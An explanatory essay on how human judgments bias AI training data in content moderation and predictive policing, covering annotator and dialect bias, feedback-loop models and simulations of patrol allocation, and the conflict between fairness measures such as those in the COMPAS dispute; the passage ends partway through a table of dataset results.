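# Human bias in AI training data: content moderation, policing and the case for transparency

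## How human judgments enter training data

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns its behaviour, such as posts that someone has marked as toxic or harmless, police reports, photographs of faces and huge collections of text. A training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, so programmers do not write its rules by hand. The system then applies the pattern it has learned to new cases. If the people who produced the examples were consistently biased in one direction, the pattern can have the same bias. Social media companies use these systems to find posts that break their rules, and police forces use them to forecast crime and match faces.

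When an AI system treats groups unequally, critics often blame "biased data". Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, objected that the phrase covers too many separate problems to help anyone solve them. They proposed asking what could go wrong at each step, from collecting the data to using the system every day.

### From a post to a removal

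A moderation classifier is a model that sorts posts into categories such as "hate speech" and "not hate speech", usually by giving each post a score. Before it is trained, people write a policy that defines the categories and choose the posts it will learn from. User reports are one source of posts, but a poor one. TSPA, a professional association for people who enforce platforms' rules, warns in its curriculum that users often misunderstand the rules and that some file false reports to harass others. Another source is human review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sends posts to reviewers partly based on how likely they are to break the rules, and trains its technology on every decision the reviewers make. Posts that don't look suspicious are therefore less likely to receive a human label.

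Annotators then attach the labels. They may be the company's own moderators, contractors, or workers hired through a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Trained moderators know the policy best, according to TSPA, but when it doesn't clearly apply to a post, their own experience and outlook affect the label. Reviewers also tend to work in a few large hubs, which can bias the labels towards views common in those places. Annotators often disagree, so a company may let several of them vote on each post, which corrects one person's mistakes but not a bias that most of the voters share.

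Engineers train the classifier on some of the labelled posts and test it on others. If the same annotators labelled both sets, a high test score shows only that the classifier's labels match theirs, and reproducing their mistakes raises the score.

The finished classifier gives each new post a score, say from 0 to 1, and the platform acts on posts that score above a threshold it sets. In TSPA's example, the platform automatically removes anything above 0.99 and queues posts between 0.8 and 0.99 for a person to check. People choose these thresholds too, and may base them as much on how many reviewers are available as on any principle. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes the same division of labour, with one model predicting whether a post is hate speech and a separate system deleting the post, demoting it or passing it to a reviewer, whose verdict becomes another training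 example.

### From an incident to a police decision

Crime-forecasting tools learn from police records, which include an incident only if somebody reports it or an officer discovers it. Rashida Richardson of Northeastern University made this point at a US workshop recorded in the National Academies' proceedings, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025). Charlotte Gill of George Mason University added that a problem that worries residents a great deal may be missing from official data because nobody called the police.

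An officer who attends decides what to write down, which offence to name and whether to arrest anyone. A model then computes scores from these records. Place-based tools score areas, on the theory that reported crimes cluster. Person-based tools score individuals for their risk of committing a crime, but Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told the same workshop that arrests are the only outcome data available for this. Strictly speaking, a model trained on arrests learns to predict a police decision. Arrests include wrongful ones and leave out every crime for which officers arrested nobody.

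Face recognition software learns from images of faces and doesn't need crime records. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes the steps in a 2026 briefing. The software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template, and scores how similar that template is to others in a database. People decide whose faces go into the database or onto a watchlist, which image to search with, and where to set the similarity threshold. In a search after a crime, the software lists the most similar faces, and an operator checks them before passing a match to investigators. With live cameras, nearby officers receive an alert and decide what to do.

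Elizabeth Joh of the University of California, Davis, calls that last step the "handoff problem". For example, an officer who has seen many predictions for one part of town may begin to concentrate on it even when no current prediction points there, an effect nobody designed the tool to have. Any crime the officer finds there enters the records, which can start a feedback loop.

### Label, selection and historical bias

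Label bias is systematic error in labels that differs between groups of people. The best-known case involves African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises 2019 work by Sap and colleagues on this case. In widely used hate-speech datasets, features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels, and models trained on those datasets labelled tweets in that variety offensive up to twice as often as others. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to label it offensive. The wording of the tweets was the same, so at least part of the problem came from the labelling.

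Selection bias arises when some people, places or kinds of text appear in the data more often than others. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images. About 45 percent of the images came from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India. A classifier trained on it did worse at categories such as "bridegroom" when the photographs came from India or Pakistan, a problem that would occur even if every label were correct.

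Historical bias occurs when records are accurate but the practice behind them was unjust. Richardson points to redlining, the refusal of mortgages and other services in Black neighbourhoods, which helped to concentrate social problems in poor, non-White districts. Suresh and Guttag note that even a perfect count of crime might show more of it in those districts. A model trained on that count would direct more police attention to people whom redlining had already harmed.

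These biases overlap in practice. If police patrol one district more heavily, they make more arrests there for the same amount of crime. The district is then over-represented in the data, and being arrested is also a less accurate proxy for having committed a crime there than elsewhere. Distinguishing the biases is still useful because they need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She adds photographs of women until the sexes are balanced, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and marks women down. He also adds more women to the data, but nothing changes because his labels are ratings by people who had marked women down.

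### Statistical error and unfairness

Statisticians use "bias" to mean a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value, while in public argument it usually means unfair treatment. The two often coincide, as they do when a classifier wrongly flags the harmless posts of one group. They differ in another of Suresh and Guttag's cases, an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Search results with 5 percent women would match that share and contain no statistical error by that measure, but they might reinforce the idea that running a company is a man's job. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. This made them less accurate as a reflection of the Fortune 500, but we can't determine whether it was an improvement by counting chief executives.

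*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces disagreement about bias in data to prior views about equality. One view, "what you see is what you get", treats recorded differences between people as legitimate grounds for unequal results. The other assumes that the groups are fundamentally equal. An accurately recorded difference counts as historical bias only under that assumption. Measurement can show that a label is wrong, but calling a correct record biased also requires a moral premise. People who appear to be arguing about the numbers in police data often disagree about that premise.

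### Error rates, thresholds and paired tests

Suppose a classifier checks posts by two groups of users, and careful readers have already established which posts are harmful. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 50 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| Harmful posts | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful posts missed | 40 | 40 |
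| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful posts that it misses. Group B loses harmless posts at twice the rate of group A but gets no better protection from harmful ones. Overall accuracy, about 90 percent here, does not show this difference.

Raising the threshold means flagging fewer posts, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. Lowering it does the reverse. People can reasonably want different settings. Suresh and Guttag observe that a police force may care most about not missing anyone dangerous, while residents may care most about not being mistaken for dangerous. There is also no single agreed test of fairness between groups. Redmiles counted at least 21 computational definitions of fairness, and no system can meet all of them at once.

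An error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. POST reports that London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts from live face recognition in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and gives a false positive rate of 0.0003 percent. The ten wrong alerts are about 0.5 percent of all alerts, so POST's rate makes sense only as a share of all the faces the cameras scanned, some three million. Both figures can be right, but the larger one is more useful to a person officers have just stopped because of an alert.

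A gap like the one in the table may arise because group B writes more often about difficult subjects, rather than because the classifier reacts to the group itself. TSPA notes that frequent targets of hate speech also tend to discuss it, and that a post about hate speech shares much of its vocabulary with hate speech. A paired test is designed to rule this explanation out. The tester changes only the group cue in an input (the dialect, a name, an identity word) and compares the outputs. If "I am a gay man" scores higher for toxicity than "I am a straight man", the subject matter cannot be the reason. Sabadin and colleagues cite Dixon and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that an identity word that appears disproportionately in abusive training examples becomes a false signal of abuse. Dialect is harder to swap than an identity word because rewriting a sentence may also change its tone, so the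 tester has to check that it still means the same.

### Language models as moderators

Moderation now uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, alongside classifiers built for one task. Meta announced in January 2025 that it had started using language models for a "second opinion" on some decisions, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. The models have since taken over about half of the company's requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the Financial Times.

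Developers make such a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. People wrote most of that text, and developers use automatic rules or classifiers, called pretraining filters, to decide which of it to keep. In post-training, they tune the model on examples, human preferences or rewards. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model made this way. Its developers took Gemma 3-4B, a pretrained general model from Google DeepMind, and tuned it on examples to return the verdict "safe" or "unsafe", with a list of the rules broken if the user wants one.

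Other systems take the policy as an input. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model receives an instruction, a written policy and a post, and returns a label with a probability. The platform can apply a threshold to that probability, as before. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also works from a policy that the developer supplies. With these systems, a platform can change its rules without collecting new labels from annotators. But Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argues that a policy in a prompt cannot fully govern what the model does. If a rule bans "demeaning" language, the model must still decide what counts as demeaning, and it does so based on the text and examples in its earlier training. That training data is uneven across languages. Sabadin and colleagues cite evidence that multilingual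 models learn from far more English than any other language, and note that recent moderation models get much of their safety data in other languages by machine translation from English.

Older human labels are also still in use. Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, heise online reports, so any bias in those decisions can add to bias the models picked up in pretraining. Human judgments also serve as the standard for testing. Before deploying a system, Meta compares its decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026). Meta says the new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees interviewed by the Guardian complained that the systems miss nuance,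 particularly outside English. Both could be true, because the average over all posts can improve even if the systems do badly in one language.

### Unequal outputs with other causes

Unequal results can come from sources other than training data, such as the threshold a platform uses to flag posts. Harmless posts in one language may score higher than those in another, even though the platform applies the same threshold to both. Sabadin and colleagues point out that the position of a language's scores relative to a fixed threshold can determine whether its speakers face mostly wrongful flags or mostly missed abuse. Training may well have produced the difference in scores, but the platform could shrink or widen the resulting gap by moving a threshold, without retraining the model.

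Facial recognition is less accurate with old custody photographs, poor CCTV footage, crowds and partly covered faces. POST cites an increase of up to 9.3 percent in the error rate of live systems outside test conditions. If the police hold worse photographs of one group than of another, a model can make more errors on that group even if its training images were perfectly balanced.

People who use a model's output can also add disparities. Suresh and Guttag call this deployment bias. Their example is the risk score, which developers build to estimate the chance of a future crime, but which some courts have used to help set the length of a sentence. Such a court can give different sentences to two defendants with the same score, and nothing in the training data would explain the difference.

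## Mathematical models and simulations of policing from biased records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a model of the feedback loop between patrols and crime records that is simple enough to solve exactly. Some of the model's results follow from arithmetic alone, while others depend on how the police learn about crimes.

### The urn model

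Ensign and colleagues model one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for every recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the patrol finds a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the other district leave no record that day. The model assumes that patrols find crime at each district's true rate, so officers' prejudice does not affect the results.

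Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime. The urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. Over the first 100 days, the officer spends about 60 days in A and 40 in B, and finds about six crimes in A and four in B. The urn now holds about 66 balls for A and 44 for B, still 60 percent for A. The extra crimes recorded in A come only from the extra patrols, but they match the forecast, so a police force that checked its forecasts against its own records would find nothing wrong.

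The 60 percent is an average over many possible runs. The next ball is red with probability 0.6, so A's expected share after it is 0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101, which is still 0.6, and the same holds after any number of balls. In a single run, the share moves around at first and then settles, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. The final share follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. From 60 and 40, A's final share lies between about 50 and 70 percent in 95 percent of runs. From 6 and 4, the average is still 60 percent but the standard deviation is about 15 percentage points, so chance in the first few weeks can permanently set the pattern of patrols. If the officer had chosen a district each day by tossing a fair coin, the new records would have approached the correct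 even split.

Now suppose the true rates differ slightly, so that a patrol finds crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent in B. Ensign and colleagues want each district to receive patrols in proportion to its crime, which would give B 11 out of every 21, or about 52 percent. They prove that B's share instead approaches 100 percent, whatever the starting records. A visit to B is slightly more likely to add a ball than a visit to A, and B's advantage compounds because each added ball makes further visits more likely.

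However, the theorem concerns the very long run. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts at 60 to 40 in A's favour needs roughly 6,900 recorded incidents before B catches up with A, and far more before patrols abandon A. Discarding old records speeds this up because each new incident then carries more weight. Forecasting software often discards them by training only on a recent period.

### Discounting what patrols find

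Ensign and colleagues propose discounting incidents that police found because they were already there. If 60 percent of patrols go to A and the rest to B, the system discards 60 percent of the incidents that patrols discover in A and 40 percent of those they discover in B. If patrols find incidents at a rate of 10 percent in both areas, 100 patrols find six in A and four in B. The system keeps 40 percent of the six and 60 percent of the four, which is 2.4 in both cases, so A's share of patrols drifts from 60 percent towards 50. If the true rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, the system keeps 2.4 and 2.64 incidents, which is the same 10 to 11 ratio as the true rates.

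Survey statisticians apply the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. The remedy changes only a forecasting system's input data, so a police force could use it without seeing the vendor's code. But the force would need an accurate log of where its officers went, and the remedy assumes that twice as many patrols find twice as many incidents.

### Adding crimes that victims report

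*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in which victims and witnesses reported about 80 percent of the crimes that police heard about, while officers on the scene reported about 6 percent. Residents can call the police when no officer is nearby, so their reports provide information about districts that officers didn't visit.

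Including residents' reports makes a large difference in the urn model. If the system uses only these reports, there is no loop, and A's share approaches r_A/(r_A + r_B), where r_A and r_B are the two districts' reporting rates. If it gives reports and patrol discoveries equal weight, and both follow the true rates of 10 and 11 percent, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts B's long-run share at 53.6 percent. B's share no longer runs away, but it is slightly above the correct figure of 52.4 percent. The urn without reports is therefore a poor description of burglary, which police mostly hear about from victims. It fits drug possession better, because there is usually no victim to call the police.

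Reports help only if people in different places are equally likely to make them. Suppose crime is equal in A and B, but residents report 50 percent of crimes in A and 30 percent in B. A's share then approaches 50/(50 + 30), or 62.5 percent. Adding patrol discoveries at equal rates doesn't change that figure, because they reinforce the split the reports produced. The discount doesn't solve this either, because it corrects only for where the patrols went. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may fail if reports don't reflect actual crime levels.

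People differ in how willing they are to report crime. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews studies in which residents who saw the police as just and legitimate were more willing to report. One study linked neighbourhood poverty to weaker intentions to report, although a later analysis of a national survey found this link only among men. Police also decide which reports to accept. The 2024 paper on under-reporting describes research in Kensington in which police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

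These differences can counteract the patrol loop. Heavy patrols increase a district's recorded crime, while distrust of the police reduces it, so a poor district could end up with too many patrols or too few. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova simulated the effect of lower reporting in 2021 with synthetic crime data for Bogotá. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results: two different forecasting models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the actual crime rate. Police forces cannot simply work out the missing crimes from their own data. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing a district's reporting profile with those of similar districts, but cautions that an unusual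 profile is not an estimate of how much crime went unrecorded.

### The Oakland simulation

The best-known simulation, in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), predates the urn model. It tested an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest American vendors of crime-forecasting software. The algorithm, which comes from earthquake research, predicts the crime rate in a place by starting with a constant background rate and adding a contribution from each past incident there. Each contribution shrinks exponentially with time, as the risk of aftershocks does. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a common objection to the analogy, that seismographs are everywhere and detect every earthquake, whereas police records depend on where somebody was looking.

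Lum and Isaac estimated drug crime in Oakland, California, without police data by combining a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly uniform across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them. The researchers then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

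That result involves no feedback, since the algorithm only reproduced a pattern already in the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crime by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the added crimes back into the algorithm. The gap between the predicted rates for targeted and untargeted places then grew over the year.

The 20 percent figure was an assumption, and so was the national survey's accuracy for one city. The survey also counts people who use drugs, while arrests may partly reflect where people sell them or use them in the open. These problems could change the size of the gap, but their effect would have to be very large to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests. The choice of offence is a more serious limit, because drug crime depends unusually heavily on police discovery, which makes the Oakland example close to a worst case.

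Ensign and colleagues reused the Oakland data to compare two districts. The one with the most records had 609 past incidents, 87 times as many as a randomly chosen district with 7, but its estimated daily drug use was only 1.6 times as high. In the urn model with old records gradually removed, all patrols ended up in the first district, although its correct share was 61 percent. When the researchers ran PredPol's algorithm on the same pair for a simulated year, its forecasts varied widely from one run to the next and didn't settle at the correct rate. After they discounted the discovered incidents, the forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct rate.

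### Loops that begin with random data

A feedback loop can start even from records that, unlike Oakland's, aren't skewed. *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, 2022) simulated crimes scattered at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so that no cell was truly more dangerous than another. To represent extra patrols, the simulation made crimes more likely to be recorded in cells where the algorithm predicted more crime. Some cells happened to have more crimes in the first few days, which attracted patrols, and the patrols recorded more of the crimes there. The loop was visible by the tenth simulated day, and by day 48 the grid had separated into heavily policed cells and neglected ones.

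Chapman and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm can create a biased loop on its own, but their further tests support a narrower claim. When they stopped patrols from generating records, the algorithm correctly treated the random crimes as background and no loop formed. Semsar and colleagues object that this test changed the data and not the algorithm, which suggests that the loop comes from the two together. The loop also disappeared when patrols added little to what the police would have recorded anyway. One of the setups that did produce a loop had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in every cell. When Chapman and colleagues used lower crime numbers from real UK police data, the algorithm reinforced itself less, but its predictions also had little to do with where crime was, and they call the result inconclusive.

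### Predictive and ordinary hot-spot policing in Baltimore

Police sent officers to "hot spots" long before they bought forecasting software, and they chose those spots using the same records. Showing that the software produces a feedback loop therefore doesn't show that it is worse than the practice it replaces. Semsar and colleagues used 207,447 Baltimore crime records from 2019 and 2020 to compare PredPol's algorithm with two versions of hot-spot mapping, which smooths past crimes into a density map. One version used the previous month of records and the other about a year.

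Each simulation lasted 300 days, and the researchers averaged the results of 20 runs. Every day the method being tested allocated officers to neighbourhoods, the officers detected some of the real crimes from that day, and the detections were added to the data for the next day. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting a given crime, so two officers together had a 75 percent chance. The researchers tried all eight combinations of 40 or 400 officers, with or without crimes reported by residents, and all crime types or aggravated assault alone.

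PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. To measure racial fairness, the researchers divided each neighbourhood's share of officers by its share of crime and compared the averages for Black and White neighbourhoods. PredPol had the smallest gap in six settings. However, its patrols became more unevenly spread over time in all eight settings, while patrols based on the one-month map did so in six and those based on the one-year map in three. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six settings. When the researchers varied the reporting rate, PredPol detected about 28 percent more crime than the one-month map but only about 5 percent more than the one-year map. Much of PredPol's advantage over ordinary practice may therefore come from using a longer history.

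The direction of the bias was less predictable than the Oakland study suggests. Black neighbourhoods received more policing on average in most simulations. But when the systems used all crime types, police attention shifted over time towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. With PredPol, it shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the data included only aggravated assaults. The Baltimore data cover what the FBI calls Part 1 crimes, which are serious violent and property offences and don't include drug offences. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they ran similar software on records of different crimes.

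The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, so it can't detect bias already in the records. It applies a 40 percent reporting rate to every neighbourhood, which excludes the unequal reporting that caused the harm in Bogotá. It also assumes that patrols never deter crime. The researchers warn that PredPol's lead might not last in a longer simulation, because its patrols became concentrated faster than those of the one-year map.

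### A second simulation of Baltimore, with Chicago

In *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, published in March 2026, Barman and Barman reported a more dramatic result. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial examples and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. Each month they trained it on the locations of recorded crimes and used it to generate positions for 60 officers. An officer within 700 feet of a crime had an 85 percent chance of detecting it. The main measure was the detection rate for crimes assigned to Black residents divided by the rate for crimes assigned to White residents. Race was assigned at random according to each neighbourhood's census figures.

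For Baltimore this ratio averaged 0.95 in 2017, 0.08 in 2018 and 15,714 in 2019. For Chicago in 2022 it was 0.22. The figure for 2019 is so large because the ratio divides by the detection rate for White residents, which was almost zero in most months. The average difference between the two rates that year was only 1.6 percentage points.

The paper also contradicts itself. For Baltimore in 2019, its sensitivity analysis gives a ratio of about 0.08 with the same 60 officers, and its test of a correction starts from 0.51. Both ratios would mean that police detected crimes assigned to White residents more often, the reverse of the headline result. Halving the number of officers changes the ratio from 0.08 to 7.7. The paper also reports 264 monthly observations, but its experimental design would produce only 88. Because of these discrepancies, the figures can't establish even the direction of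 the bias in Baltimore.

Barman and Barman did not simulate a feedback loop either, although they write about amplification. They trained each month's network on real crime records, never on the simulated detections, and left repeated rounds to future work. They also tested a correction, replacing 30 percent of the training incidents with artificial ones spread equally over racial groups. The detection rate rose from 3.4 to 4.9 percent for Black residents and fell from 6.7 to 1.6 percent for White residents, so the gap reversed but stayed at 3.3 percentage points. With a fixed number of officers, changing the data moves patrols from one place to another, with no guarantee that the shift will be the right size. However, this was a single test on data from one city and one year.

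### From simulations to real police forces

These models and simulations cannot show whether deployed systems behave the same way. Researchers chose the chance that a patrol detects a crime and assumed that officers go exactly where the software sends them. The results also cannot establish whether a particular police force feeds its patrols' discoveries back into the software, or how many of its records come from patrols. A later section covers more direct evidence from a randomised trial in Los Angeles and case studies of unlawfully produced police data.

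Simulations can still refute a general claim. PredPol's founders described their system as race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes. The Oakland study shows that such a system can target racial groups unequally when the records it uses are racially skewed. Simulations can also suggest how much bias is needed to affect a forecasting model. Semsar and colleagues describe work by Brantingham, who removed or added between 2 and 20 percent of the crimes in a real dataset to imitate officers who downgrade or upgrade offences. Removals had to be substantial before they noticeably changed the model's parameters, while additions changed them noticeably at 10 percent.

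### Why fairness measures conflict

Tools that score individuals face a difficulty that doesn't depend on feedback. It came to light in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that high-risk scores were equally reliable for both groups, because similar proportions of those who received one went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true. When two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, as these did, a score that is equally reliable for both will almost always have different error rates for each.

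The proof needs two more terms. The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends, and precision is the share of high-risk flags that are right. Suppose two groups of 3,000 people have recorded base rates of 20 and 40 percent. In both groups, the tool misses 30 percent of reoffenders, so it correctly flags the other 70 percent. Its precision is 0.6 for both, which means four wrong flags for every six right ones.

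| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Recorded as reoffending | 600 | 1,200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 420 | 840 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 280 | 560 |
| Not recorded as reoffending | 2,400 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 11.7% | 31.1% |

Group 2 has more reoffenders, so it has more right flags, and equal precision then requires more wrong flags as well. Those wrong flags also fall on a smaller number of people who did not reoffend. In general, with p for the base rate:

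False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If precision and the miss rate are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives. Better engineering that doesn't eliminate false positives can only shift the inequality to precision or the miss rate.

The COMPAS data cover 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, with recorded base rates of 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that equalising false positive rates while keeping precision equal would mean missing about 70 percent of Black reoffenders. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. But the formula doesn't explain the entire gap between individuals with similar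 records. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of people who don't reoffend, x, should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do, y.

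Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of reoffenders. The average score in the group therefore equals its base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p, and so x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p)

For a base rate of 20 percent this gives x = 0.25(1 − y), and for 40 percent it gives x = 0.67(1 − y). Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. The only other way to meet the three conditions is for the groups to have equal base rates, because the two equations are then the same. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't assume that software assigns the probabilities, so it applies equally to a judge who does.

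### When enforcement produces the base rates

The theorems take the recorded outcomes as given, and Kleinberg and colleagues state that their result doesn't depend on how the labels were produced. This makes the result very general, but it also means the proof can't show whether a difference in base rates reflects what people did or what police recorded.

Suppose that 40 percent of the people in both groups in the table actually reoffend, but police catch all the reoffenders in group 2 and only half of those in group 1. The recorded base rates are then 20 percent in group 1 and 40 percent in group 2. By the formula, the measured false positive rates must differ by as much as before, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. The measured rates are also wrong, because 600 of the 2,400 people in group 1 with no recorded reoffence did reoffend, and if the tool flags one of them, the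 correct prediction counts as a false positive. If the base rates were measured from actual behaviour, they would be equal, and the theorem would no longer rule out meeting all the conditions at once.

Records can also hide a real difference in behaviour. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation of her own analysis. In 2015 American police cleared 46 percent of the violent crimes and 19.4 percent of the property crimes they knew about, so many people who count as non-reoffenders may have reoffended without being arrested. She writes that empirical tests of fairness may be misleading if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups.

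ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which measure mattered, but both measures used recorded reoffending, so choosing between them can't correct for unequal enforcement. Correcting for it requires a measure of offending that doesn't come from the police, like the drug survey in the Oakland study. The United States has a national survey of crime victims, but Lum and Isaac point out that it can't easily reveal bias in a particular city's records.

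## Studies of the people who label online speech

The Oakland study used a health survey to check police records. Researchers who study online speech have no such outside measure, because whether a post is offensive is a matter of judgment. They therefore vary who labels the posts, or what the annotators know, and see whether the labels change.

### Dialect, labels and the models trained on them

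Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced the effect of dialect from the labels to the finished model in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, the source of the findings on African American English mentioned earlier. They used two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with an earlier model, which had learned from 60 million tweets and census data which words are typical of Black or white areas. In the smaller collection, the estimated probability of African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the larger collection, its correlation with "abusive" was 0.35. The correlations with the most serious labels were much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" and 0.14 for "hateful".

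The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its errors on tweets it had not seen.

| Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: wrongly labelled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller collection: wrongly labelled harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger collection: wrongly labelled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger collection: wrongly labelled harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

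Both classifiers were too strict with one dialect and too lenient with the other. This was not visible in overall accuracy, since the first classifier correctly labeled 94.3 percent of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5 percent of the white-aligned ones. The table may also understate the problem, because it does not count an error when a classifier copied the annotators' mistake.

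The gap carried over to new tweets. In a set of 56 million, the classifiers were more than twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive or abusive. In another set, whose authors had stated their own race, the first classifier labeled tweets by African American authors offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors. Both comparisons assume that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, which the researchers acknowledge they did not test.

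Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect, and the third received a prompt to think about the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet judged that tweets in African American English could offend somebody 42.5 percent of the time. The figure was 33.1 percent for workers who saw the dialect and 30.1 percent for those prompted to consider race. When workers were asked whether the tweets offended them personally, only the prompt about race made a significant difference, lowering the figure from 26.9 to 18 percent.

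The experiment can't show which labels were right. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But it does show that the label depended on information that annotators usually don't get, and that a classifier given only the text doesn't get either.

### Five datasets with different annotators

If careless crowdworkers were the only source of bias in the labels, better-informed annotators should remove it. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained the same simple type of classifier on five sets of labelled tweets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. Academics had labelled two of the sets, feminist and anti-racism activists one, and crowdworkers the other two. The researchers applied each classifier to tweets by users whose vocabulary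 was typical of either Black or white Americans. They then repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained a variant of the n-word that many Black speakers use harmlessly among themselves.

| Annotators | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio | Ratio when all tweets contain the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics (first set) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
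| Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| US crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| US crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Academics (second set) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Crowdworkers, 48% in Venezuela | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
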